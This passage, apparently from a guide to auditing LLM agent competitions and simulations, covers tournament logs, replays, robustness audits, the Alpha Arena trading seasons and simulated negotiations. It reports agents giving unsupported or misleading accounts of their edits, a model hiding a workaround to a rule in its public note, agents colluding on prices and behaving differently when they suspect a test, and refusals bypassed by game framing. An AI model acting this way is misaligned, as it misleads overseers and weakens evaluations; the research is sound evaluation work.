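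The researchers also compared a model's programs across ten parallel tournaments against the same opponent, measuring how similar they were at each round. The programs grew less alike as the rounds went on, so an explanation of one run's strategy may not apply to another run of the same model. This comparison does not measure how much a program changed from one round to the next, which an organiser would have to calculate separately.

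GPT-5 checked the reasons for the edits by reading the record of each round and answering three questions. Three of the researchers tested its judgements on 100 records.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could anything the agent had looked at justify the edit? | Not in more than 65% of rounds for every model except the Claude Sonnets, and not in almost 80% for o3 |
| Did the agent give an unsupported reason for a defeat? | In more than 17% of rounds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 46% in the game BattleSnake |
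| Did the agent test the change? | In 56% of rounds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50% for GPT-5, and about 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 |

Agents often inferred why they had lost from the first lines of one game's log, although those lines did not show the decisive moment. An organiser can catch this mistake by checking which parts of the log an agent opened before it gave its reason.

An edit can be good even when the model's reason for it is unsupported. Most of o3's edits had no basis in anything it had looked at, yet it finished third of the eight models, close behind GPT-5. It may have relied on general knowledge of the games. An entrant deciding whether to keep a change should therefore test the change itself, whatever reason the model gave for it.

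Yang and colleagues also argue that models adapt poorly after a defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. This could happen without any failure to adapt, because rounds that follow a loss are more often against stronger opponents. Suppose a model never changes its program and has a 95% chance of winning each round in 70% of its tournaments and a 15% chance in the others. It would win 71% of rounds overall, but only 25% of those that follow a loss. A better test would compare results before and after a loss within the same pairing, or use opponents that do not change. The researchers' other test does the latter by having models climb a ladder of fixed programs written by people.

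Some systems also record how a program came about. *ProxyWar* (2026) combines tournaments with stages for testing and repairing the programs that models write. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrites a program for a capture-the-flag game, starting from a simple plan with two attackers and one defender. For major rewrites, the system randomly picks one of five instructions, including one to use a completely different algorithm and one to adjust only the settings. The log should include the instruction because a sudden change of strategy may result from it rather than from what the model learned from its defeats.

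### When the cause lies with the other player

An agent's results can also change because its rival has changed. This is easy to check with programs, because the organiser can run old and new versions against each other. In this invented example, an agent's win rate falls from 60% in round 7 to 40% in round 8.

| | Rival's program from round 7 | Rival's program from round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program from round 7 | Agent wins 60% | Agent wins 30% |
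| Agent's program from round 8 | Agent wins 70% | Agent wins 40% |

The agent's edit raised its win rate by 10 percentage points against either version of the rival, but the rival's edit lowered it by 30. If the agent blamed its own edit for the overall drop and reversed it, its win rate would fall further.

A rival can also influence how an agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20 rounds to increase its own payoff. The other, the shaper, updated its weights only after 100 rounds, by which time its opponent had updated five times, so its training rewarded moves that led the opponent to learn behavior useful to the shaper. The shaper saw only the last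 moves and a running count of the outcomes, not the opponent's weights.

Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point per round each. Against an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96, close to the maximum in this version of the game, and its opponent earned 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again, by which time the opponent had learned to keep cooperating even though the shaper almost always defected.

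In the exploited agent's own records, this would look like a failure to learn. But the same model, trained the same way, learned to defect against another ordinary learner, which suggests that the shaper was the cause. Giving one ordinary learner a summary of past moves did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's advantage came from more than extra information.

Shaping can also help both players. In the Stag Hunt, where players get the highest reward only if both hunt a stag, two ordinary learners earned an average of 1.30 each, but with a shaper, both players earned 3.96.

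These agents chose single-letter moves without writing any reasoning, and their weights changed during play. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test larger models or agents that adapt through notes. But an agent that writes lessons from its defeats also learns from what its rivals let it see, so an organiser should test a surprising lesson against other opponents before treating it as the agent's own mistake.

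### Replaying a match with one thing changed

An organiser can test whether a move or message mattered by returning to that point in the log, changing the move or message, and letting the match continue. Researchers call this counterfactual replay. In the vending machine case, the organiser could change GPT-5.6 Sol's price from $2.14 to the agreed $2.15 and see whether the price agreement lasts.

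The organiser has to decide whether to let the other agents react. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a conversation and then replays the user's later messages exactly as recorded. This isolates the effect on the model, but in a competition, the rivals' recorded answers may no longer make sense. If Sol keeps its price at $2.15, Opus 5 has no reason to accuse it of manipulation. Running the rivals live shows the full effect, including their reactions. *MACIE* (2025) instead predicts the reactions with a model learned from earlier play. This takes less computation than running the agents, but the result depends on how accurate the predictions are.

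One replay proves very little, because LLM agents often act differently in identical situations. Suppose an agent wins 50% of replays with the original message and 60% with a different one. The organiser needs about 390 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 20 of each, the win rates of two identical versions would often differ by 10 percentage points or more. Detecting a 30-point difference takes only about 40 replays of each.

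*CausalFlow* (2026) shows why a comparison with unchanged replays is necessary. It replaces one step of a failed run with several corrected versions, reruns everything after it, and holds the step responsible if at least one version succeeds. In a game with a lot of luck, almost any step could meet this standard. If an agent wins 30% of unchanged replays, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time. The model that writes the corrections also receives feedback about the failure, so it may use information the agent did not have, for example by folding a poker hand that was reasonable to call before the result was known.

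*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the same model make the decision again with the same settings, and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. The alternatives are moves the agent might really have made. But in a rerun from round 3, every later decision can also change, so the organiser needs a second set of reruns that keeps the original move in round 3 and repeats only what follows.

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that overlap. Suppose a rival sends two warnings, and either one is enough to keep an agent from cutting its price. Removing one has no effect, but when both are removed, the agent holds its price in only 20% of matches, down from 80%. *Causal Agent Replay* handles such cases with Shapley values, which SHAP also uses. Here they attribute 30 percentage points of the drop to each warning.

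The log text is often not enough to restart a match. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that hidden state, irreversible actions and changes in outside services also affect what happens next, so the organiser needs saved copies of the whole environment and the random seeds. With some commercial models, changing the history also removes the agent's hidden reasoning. Replays with an unchanged history should also run without that reasoning, so that its loss affects both versions equally.

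With enough replays, an organiser can tell how much a move or message changed the outcome for these agents in this situation. Replays can also test the reason an agent gives for a move. Suppose an agent says it raised its price because a rival promised to do the same. If it raises its price just as often in replays without the promise, it didn't need the promise to do so. If it raises its price less often, the promise mattered, but the agent may have trusted the rival or merely seen a chance to undercut it later. The prices the agent sets after the rival keeps its promise would help to show which.

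## Testing whether the result survives a rerun or a small change

An organiser can record every decision in a competition and still learn little from the result, because the winner may have been lucky or might have lost under a different prompt. While replays test the effect of a single move or message, a robustness audit reruns the competition with different random seeds, wording, opponents or models to check whether the overall result persists.

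### How much of a win rate is chance

If an agent wins 60% of $n$ independent matches, the 95% interval for its true win rate is approximately

$$0.6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

With 20 matches, the margin is about 21 points either way, so the agent's true win rate could be anywhere from 39% to 81%. Halving the margin takes four times as many matches, and 400 matches bring it down to about 5 points.

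The formula doesn't work for matches within one series if the agents adapt. An agent that happens on a good idea in its second match and writes it into its notes may win the next 18 because of it. In a series of $m$ matches whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ matches are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For example, if 400 matches consist of 20 series of 20 and the correlation is 0.5, they are worth about 38 independent matches, and the margin grows from 5 points to almost 16. An organiser can avoid estimating the correlation by calculating one win rate per series and measuring how much these rates vary. By this standard, the 150 rounds that two models play in ten CodeClash tournaments give ten results.

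### Alpha Arena's first season

Alpha Arena published far more than most competitions, but its ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best. The research lab Nof1 ran the first season from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six models each received $10,000 to trade futures on six cryptocurrencies, on an exchange where outsiders could verify the trades. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news and no history of its earlier decisions. It could bet on a rise or a fall, hold or close a position, and use leverage, which allows bets larger than the account. For each new position, it gave a short justification, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and an exit plan.

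Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) gives balances and cites Nof1's founder as the source.

| Model | Final balance, from Protos' figures | Final balance, according to ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
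| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The two reports disagree about all four losing models and about whether Grok or Gemini came fourth. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, which fits Protos' figure. The results also depended heavily on the date. On 27 October, a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money.

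Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck. It listed the short period, small sample and possible bias in the prompt as flaws, and said it did not want to name a best trading model based on one run. Rankings had also varied between its trial runs.

In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) tested the luck explanation by simulating random traders with the same assets and similar leverage and trading frequency. In about 10% of simulations, the random trader did as well as the best model had done by around 27 October. By the end of the season, none of the six models looked better than random. The 10% figure also overstates how impressive the mid-season result was, because the best model was selected from six. If six independent random traders each have a 10% chance of doing this well, at least one will do so $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$ of the time.

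### What the public notes explained

Nof1 published one of Claude's trades in full. On 19 October, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth about $67,000 in an account worth $10,259. It planned to sell at $111,000, or at $106,361 if the price fell. Claude justified the trade by citing strong momentum and an indicator that "shows room to run". It kept to the plan through 443 consecutive evaluations, until the price reached the target almost 16 hours later. The gain was about $1,840 before fees.

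These notes show that Claude followed its plan, but not whether momentum was a good reason to buy. The target was $2,974 above the purchase price and the lower limit was $1,665 below it, so a price moving at random would have reached the target first 1,665 / (1,665 + 2,974) = 36% of the time. The 443 evaluations also amount to a single bet. According to Protos, Claude made only 38 trades all season, and this one earned more than half as much as Claude eventually lost.

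The records are more useful for describing how the models traded. Claude rarely bet on prices falling, for example, and Qwen took the largest positions. Nof1 saw such habits in run after run, even as the rankings changed. Qwen, which finished first, also consistently reported the highest confidence, and GPT-5, which finished last, reported the lowest. Nof1 had found no link between confidence and success across its runs, though this season alone might suggest one.

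In one trial, Nof1 limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three holds in a row. The model's internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time, but its short public note announced a new trading plan in neutral terms, with no sign that the plan was a way around the rule. The model then went back to holding.

Small changes to the prompt mattered too. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them as oldest to newest despite explicit notes about the order, so they would have mistaken a falling price for a rising one. Reversing the list fixed the error. If the season had used the first prompt, the models' ranking would have depended partly on which of them misread it.

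### Later seasons and other trading tests

The next season, 1.5, moved to US shares and ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025 with eight models, according to the student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. The models traded a total of $320,000, Aigazine reports. At $10,000 per account, that makes 32 accounts, or four for each model, which fits the four settings the site describes.

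At one point, the winner, Grok 4.20, was up 34.59% in the "Situational Awareness" setting and 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48% in the other three, according to Aigazine. The setting may explain this gap, but so may luck, because Grok had only one account per setting. Grok was the only model in profit in all four settings, which is better evidence of skill than one large gain. But all four accounts traded through the same two weeks, so a trading habit that happened to suit that market would have helped all of them.

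The leaders of the first season did badly. Aigazine puts Qwen and DeepSeek at about $5,950 each shortly after the season ended. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) reported a separate live test in which a newer Qwen model gained almost 10% and was among the leaders, while a newer DeepSeek model made the largest loss, 15.10%. The markets, prompts and model versions all differed, so these results cannot show whether any model has lasting skill. In late November 2026, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) still mentioned only two Alpha Arena seasons.

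Nobody can rerun the same fortnight on a live market. Tests on past prices can be rerun any number of times, but *LiveTradeBench* (2025) warns that they often suffer from information leakage. For example, a model may have read during training how prices later moved. In *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), models write whole trading strategies as code, which the benchmark runs on several assets and in different market conditions. It also measures how much the results vary between repeated runs. This makes the models easier to compare, although the leakage problem remains. In a live contest, an organiser can run several copies of each model side by side. The differences between copies show how much of a result comes from the model's randomness, but all the copies depend on the same market.

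### Reformatting a persona

Games with fixed rules are much easier to rerun. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. They wrote the persona as a plain paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, keeping the meaning the same, and ran each condition 30 times.

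Switching from the paragraph to the list reduced cooperation between the GPT-5.2 agents by 76 percentage points. The same switch changed DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation by only about 1 point. Depending on which format they used, a researcher would have concluded that GPT-5.2 agents almost always cooperate or that they mostly defect.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a fuller study by the same researchers, reports a fall of 75.2 points for GPT-5.2, from 98.2% to 23.0%, with a 95% interval of 62.0 to 88.3. The study also varied how the prompt described the game and presented the history of play. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

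| Model | Persona format | Description of the game | Presentation of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 (not significant) |

A difference as large as Gemini's 13.8 points would matter in most competitions, but with 30 runs it could still be due to chance.

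The format also mattered when GPT-5.2 played against scripted opponents. Against one that always cooperates, the agent with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than the agent with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, because cooperating with this opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. The agent with the table must therefore have defected, and the other cooperated, in practically every round.

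If the software could not read an agent's answer after one retry, it recorded a defection. A persona format that led to more unreadable answers would therefore appear to make agents less cooperative. The software logs these failures, so an auditor can check whether they were more common in some formats.

The fuller study also compared play against four scripted opponents with play between two copies of a model. For GPT-5.2, the change from paragraph to list shifted cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against the scripted opponents and by 75.2 points between copies. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini, but shrank by 8.8 points for DeepSeek. Some growth is expected because two agents that respond to each other can turn one early defection into a long run of them. The scripted average also includes an opponent that always defects, and models may cooperate little with it in any format.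 An organiser who tests a prompt only against scripted opponents could badly underestimate how much its wording matters in the tournament.

### Matching the audit to the claim

Ye and colleagues sort the design choices that an audit might vary into three levels.

| Level | What it covers | Example in a pricing competition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model, its persona, its goals and its memory | Replace the model or shorten its notes |
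| Interaction | Who acts when, what they can see and do, and any intervention | Let agents see one another's prices before choosing |
| System | The structure of the environment and the number and mix of agents | Add two more sellers |

A separate group of changes leaves the design alone and alters only how the prompt presents it, as with the persona formats.

Their rule is that stronger claims need stronger audits. If a simulation only suggests an idea for further study, it is enough to show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens, such as that agents keep prices high because they fear retaliation, requires tests of the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the measurements. Claims that might guide policy need the most thorough audit. Audits should also be more thorough when the stakes are higher or the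 agents can act more freely.

The procedure has five steps. The researchers state the claim, list the changes that might affect it, and decide before running anything how large a shift would overturn it. They then report the effects with their uncertainty and limit the claim to what survived. In the second step, they also decide whether each change is relevant to the claim. If an agent beats two rivals but loses to four, the number of rivals is relevant, and the researchers can limit the claim to small markets. If the agent wins when its prompt is written as a paragraph but loses when it is written as a bulleted list, limiting the claim to paragraphs makes no sense, because nobody meant to make a claim about formatting.

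Failing to find an effect from a change does not prove that a result is robust to it. In a simulated social network, the first paper found that making agents active more often had no significant effect for GPT-5.2. The fuller study did find an effect. It compared runs with matching random seeds, which can reveal smaller differences, but other changes between the studies may also have contributed.

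Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit may cost too much for a small laboratory, and they recommend first testing whatever is most likely to undermine the claim. Passing these tests would not show that the agents behave like real people or firms.

### Crediting the model or the framework

A ranking of models can also lead readers to credit the wrong component. A trading agent usually consists of a model and a framework, the surrounding program that divides up the work, stores memories and controls risk. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined four frameworks with five models. Each combination made one decision a day about two shares, Tesla and BioMarin, and two cryptocurrencies, Bitcoin and Ether. The trades used live prices but simulated portfolios, and the results cover August and September 2025.

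The researchers concluded that the framework mattered more than the model. GPT-4.1, for example, returned 40.83% on Tesla in a framework called InvestorAgent and −38.72% in one called TradeAgent. A contest that used only one of these frameworks could have made GPT-4.1 look like an excellent trader or a terrible one.

But the model sometimes mattered a lot. In TradeAgent, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the loss on Tesla into a gain of 21.91%. By contrast, HedgeFundAgent's results on each of the four assets were identical to two decimal places with all five models. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to how it combines the opinions of sixteen specialised agents. Combining opinions would make the results similar, but probably not identical. Fixed rules that override the model would explain identical results, as would a fault that prevented the models from being swapped.

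HedgeFundAgent has a large influence on the conclusion. The table divides the variation in the published returns into parts associated with the framework and with the model, first for all four frameworks and then without HedgeFundAgent.

| Asset | Framework, all four | Model, all four | Framework, without HedgeFundAgent | Model, without HedgeFundAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 71% | 4% | 51% | 10% |
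| BioMarin | 83% | 7% | 33% | 36% |
| Bitcoin | 34% | 28% | 18% | 46% |
| Ether | 86% | 1% | 27% | 6% |

Without HedgeFundAgent, the framework still matters more than the model for Tesla and Ether, the two matter about equally for BioMarin, and the model matters more for Bitcoin. The rest of the variation comes from particular combinations of framework and model, or from luck. One run per combination is not enough to separate these two sources, which together account for two thirds of the variation for Ether. The study therefore gives good reason to test models in several frameworks, but only weak support for a general rule about whether the framework or the model matters more.

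The scoring can also affect a ranking. The paper describes "hold" as keeping the current position, but its formula gives a return of zero for every day an agent holds. If the software follows the formula, an agent that buys Tesla once and then holds it gets credit for only one day's price change. Tesla rose 46.88% over the two months, and no combination matched that.

### Carrying out the audit

Suppose an organiser wants to report that agent A earns more than agent B in a pricing game. Before the first rerun, the organiser should decide what counts as the result surviving, such as a lead of at least 5% in every test. The tests can then follow this order.

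| Step | What to change | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seeds | Only the random numbers | Everything in the prompt |
| 2. Wording | Sentence order, paragraphs or lists, synonyms | Meaning and rules |
| 3. Action labels | The names and order of the options | Payoffs |
| 4. Memory format | History as a table, a list or prose | The facts in the history |
| 5. Opponents | Their strategies, number and mix | Agents A and B |
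| 6. Model versions | The model inside each agent | The framework and prompt |

Rerunning with different seeds comes first because it shows how much results vary when nothing else changes. If A's lead ranges from −10% to 20% across seeds, a 3% lead under a new prompt is not evidence that the prompt had an effect. The organiser should use the same set of seeds for every later test, so that both versions of a prompt face the same random events.

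Labels need a separate test because a model can choose an option because of its name. The Llama model that favoured whichever action was labeled A would have looked like a better player in games where A was the right choice. Names with a moral meaning can also affect play. In one description of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ye and colleagues called the actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and agents generally cooperated more under it than under the neutral description.

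Changing only the opponents can reverse a ranking. In the Diner's Dilemma, for instance, the Llama agents earned far less or far more than their rivals depending on the mix of models in the game. If A beats B only in certain mixes, the organiser should name those mixes in the result.

Testing every combination of three wordings, two sets of labels, two memory formats, four groups of opponents and three model versions takes 144 conditions, or 4,320 runs at 30 runs each. Changing one thing at a time takes only ten conditions and 300 runs. This smaller plan misses effects that appear only in combination, so the organiser should afterwards combine the changes that had the largest effects. At the usual 5% significance level, one test in twenty will on average show a significant difference even if no change has any effect, so the organiser should apply a stricter threshold when running many tests,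 as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* does.

Model versions come last because a new version can change the results of all the earlier tests. An organiser who had tested persona formats only on DeepSeek V3.2 would have seen little reason to worry about them and would have badly underestimated their effect on GPT-5.2. When a provider replaces a model, the organiser should at least repeat the seed test and the changes that had the largest effects on the old version.

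## Judging what a simulated result says about the real world

A result can appear in every rerun of a simulation and still not hold outside it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, for example, reported prices 36% above the competitive level when three LLM agents competed. A regulator could read this as a forecast of what three firms run by people would do, or of what would happen if three firms let these agents set their prices.

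A simulated result can be read as evidence about people and firms, or about the LLM agents themselves. The first reading requires the agents to behave as people and firms do. The second can hold even if the agents are nothing like human managers, but it requires them to behave the same way once the money and customers are real.

In either case the simulation needs operational validity, meaning that it must reproduce the real phenomenon it represents, not just resemble it. Whether a simulation is valid depends on its purpose. A market simulation might correctly show that prices rise when a seller leaves, but be badly wrong about how much they rise.

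### Plausible individuals and wrong totals

In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that researchers often read a few transcripts, find the agents believable and mistakenly take this as evidence that the simulated society is realistic. An agent can sound like a voter or a manager and still decide by a different rule than a real one would. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) review 74 recent studies in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* and warn that small faults in individual agents can grow when many agents interact.

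Agents that are right on average can still produce the wrong total. Suppose each of 100 firms raises its price once a certain number of others have done so. One firm needs no others, the next needs one, the next two, and so on up to 99. The first firm raises its price, which triggers the second, and so on until all 100 have raised theirs. If every firm instead had the average threshold of 49.5, none would move first and no price would rise. A survey of average attitudes would not distinguish the two markets, because their average threshold is the same.

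LLM agents are prone to this error because they tend to act alike. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call this tendency the "average persona" problem. In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but picked the numbers in between much less often than people do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much the agents varied, and most of those that did found that the agents varied less than people do.

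Variety among agents matters less for some questions. In Schelling's classic model of segregation, simple, identical preferences are enough to divide a city, and an LLM version with fairly similar agents also produced segregated neighbourhoods.

The agents' surroundings can matter as much as the agents. Li and Tao point out that the same people may behave quite differently under another voting rule, pricing mechanism or recommendation algorithm. If a simulation consists only of agents exchanging messages, a researcher who wants to test a new recommendation algorithm can change only the wording of a prompt.

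### Predicting an experiment and simulating it

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how well simulated groups reproduce real ones. They built 30 simulations, each based on a well-known study of human behaviour, and changed one factor in each, such as whether group members could punish those who contributed little. The same models also predicted the direction of each effect without running a simulation. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so random guessing averages 0 and a perfect record scores 1.

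GLM-5.3 did best at both tasks. Its simulations moved in the right direction 66.0% of the time and in the wrong direction 20.7% of the time, for a score of 0.453. The other seven models scored between 0.14 and 0.31 in simulation. GLM-5.3's predictions scored 0.847, and all eight models predicted better than they simulated.

The prediction scores are less impressive than they look. In 27 of the 30 studies the expected effect was positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would score (27 − 3) / 30 = 0.80. Only GLM-5.3 scored higher. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these famous studies.

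The weak simulation scores are harder to dismiss, because the right results were attainable in the same 30 simulations. Agents following simple rules scored 0.853, although GLM-5.3 wrote those rules with full knowledge of how the environments worked, which the simulated participants lacked. Telling the participants what the model itself had predicted raised their score only to 0.520, an increase that could be due to chance.

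In one of the failures, a comment that started with an extra vote should have attracted more votes, but all 12 simulated readers voted for it whatever its starting score. In another, an innovation should have spread further through a network of tight clusters than through a random one. In one pair of runs, half of the agents who heard about the innovation adopted it in each network. But in the clustered network, the agents linking the first cluster to the rest declined it, so only 8 of 14 agents heard about it, compared with all 14 in the random network.

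Zheng and colleagues also show mathematically that matching each individual's behaviour is not enough. Suppose two players each pick 0 or 1 at random and then pick again, and the first player always repeats its choice. If the second player also repeats its own, they match half the time. If the second player instead sees the first one's choice, a person who copies it will always match, while a model that does the opposite never will. Each player still picks 1 half the time in every round, so comparing individual choices with human data would not reveal the difference.

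The researchers argue that such errors accumulate from step to step, and they found worse results in studies with more steps between the changed factor and the outcome. This evidence is indirect, because they graded the number of steps by hand on a scale from 1 to 4 and did not observe errors passing from one step to the next. There were also clear exceptions. One of the most complex simulations always went in the right direction, while one with a grade of 2 scored −0.80.

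### Reasoning ability and realistic negotiation

A model that reasons better may not simulate people better. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, distinguishes a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which should behave as a range of real people would, including those who hesitate, concede late or settle for a poor deal.

Andric had five agents negotiate over a regulation for up to 15 turns, and an authority decided whatever they left unresolved. The study used four model families and three scenarios, two about limits on banks' trading and one about emergency electricity cuts.

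| Agents | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Reasoning off, no private notes | 1 of 180 |
| Reasoning on, no private notes | 0 of 135 |
| Private notes on concessions and open issues | 141 of 180 |
| Scripted agents that concede as the deadline approaches (one scenario) | 14 of 15 |

Reasoning didn't change the outcomes, but it could make the failure harder to notice. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened its position in 93% of runs, and no two runs followed the same path. Someone who checked only for variety and willingness to compromise would have approved it, although all 15 runs ended without agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn of every run, so its failure was easier to notice.

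With 15 failures in 15 runs, the true failure rate could still be below 100%. The lower end of the 95% interval is

$$\frac{15}{15 + 1.96^2} \approx 80\%$$

Real negotiations over US regulations reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases. The agents with notes erred toward too much agreement, since two of the model families almost always compromised. Notes led to agreement only when the agents wrote them themselves. Agents given a ready-made summary of who had softened their position and how much time remained reached no agreements.

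No people played these scenarios, so the study can reveal implausible results but can't establish the right agreement rate. The parties also had no numerical payoffs, so the scripted agents prove only that agreement was possible, not that holding out for the authority's decision was a mistake.

The study also does not show that reasoning makes simulated people less realistic in general. The endings were already wrong without it. Andric cites research in which extra computation did not bring models' answers closer to people's, but also a study by Guiomar and colleagues in which reasoning brought a model closer to human thinking in a task without other agents. An organiser would have to test each model and setting against human results.

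### The dispute over simulated people

Supporters of LLM simulation point out that experiments with people are slow and expensive, and that some would be unethical. Language models have reproduced several classic experiments and approximated how different demographic groups answer surveys. Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that models can predict the results of social science experiments. A simulation that doesn't copy reality closely can still be useful, as Schelling's was, if it suggests a mechanism that researchers can look for among real people.

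Critics reply that the main obstacle is validating the results, not the models' ability. Andric cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg (2025) among those taking this view. Wu and colleagues add that "predictions" of past events can suffer from the same information leakage as trading tests on past prices, and removing names and dates doesn't reliably prevent this. They also object to treating agents' explanations of their own decisions as evidence that a simulation reflects real social behaviour. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would only describe how the model decided, not how a person would have.

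Much of the disagreement is about how far a model's success at simulating single answers carries over to simulating groups. The experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Andric suggest that, so far, it often doesn't. They are a good reason to distrust a simulated market or negotiation that nobody has compared with a real one, but they don't undermine using a model to draft a survey or find hypotheses worth testing on people.

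### Agents that recognise a test

When a simulation is meant to forecast the agents' own behaviour, the agents don't have to resemble people. The danger is that they recognise the simulation and act differently in it. An agent may take more risks if it believes nobody will be harmed, or fewer if it believes somebody is grading it. Vending-Bench agents gave both kinds of reason in their notes.

A single average can hide the difference. If an agent recognises the test in a share $r$ of runs, and colludes at a rate of $c_1$ in those runs and $c_2$ in the others, the organiser observes

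$$r\,c_1 + (1-r)\,c_2$$

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of the tests and colludes in 2% of those, but in 42% of the rest. The observed collusion rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10%. In real operation, where the agent has no reason to suspect a test, the rate could be 42%.

To test whether agents behave differently when they suspect a simulation, the organiser can replace obviously invented names and suspiciously round figures with realistic ones, keep the incentives the same, and see whether the collusion rate changes. If it rises as the simulation becomes more realistic, the original rate was probably an underestimate. This is better than separating the runs by whether the reasoning trace mentions a test, which is unreliable because traces leave things out. Runs that arouse suspicion may also be unusual in other ways.

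Calling a decision a game can also strongly affect whether a model answers. While preparing *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the researchers found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models answered. This is an effect of framing and doesn't show that the models detected a test. Even so, results from the game would be a poor guide to what Claude Sonnet does when someone asks it directly.

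The most direct evidence would come from comparing the same agent, with the same model version and prompt, in simulation and in real use. Trading is well suited to this because small trades barely affect prices. An organiser could run many copies of an agent on the same live prices, tell half of them that the money is real and the other half that it is simulated, and compare the risks they take. A pricing agent is harder to compare because its decisions change what its rivals do next. The organiser could instead take situations from the agent's real logs, replay them in simulation, and compare the agent's choices with the original ones.

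### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models read a description of each option but not its value on the software's scale, which ran from −95 to 1,000.

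A model first assessed the situation and its opponent, and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, and explained how the action fitted its prediction. The software passed the text of each stage to the next. It also sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and told only the side whose action it had changed that this was an accident. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning across the games.

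The design makes it easy to check some of this text against what then happened, which makes the results useful findings about the models. On average, Claude's predictions missed the opponent's actual move by 85 points on the scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they went further than announced 70% of the time.

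### What the games show about the models

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. The difference in its escalation was clearer. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline, counting both sides of its game against itself, and in all eight with one.

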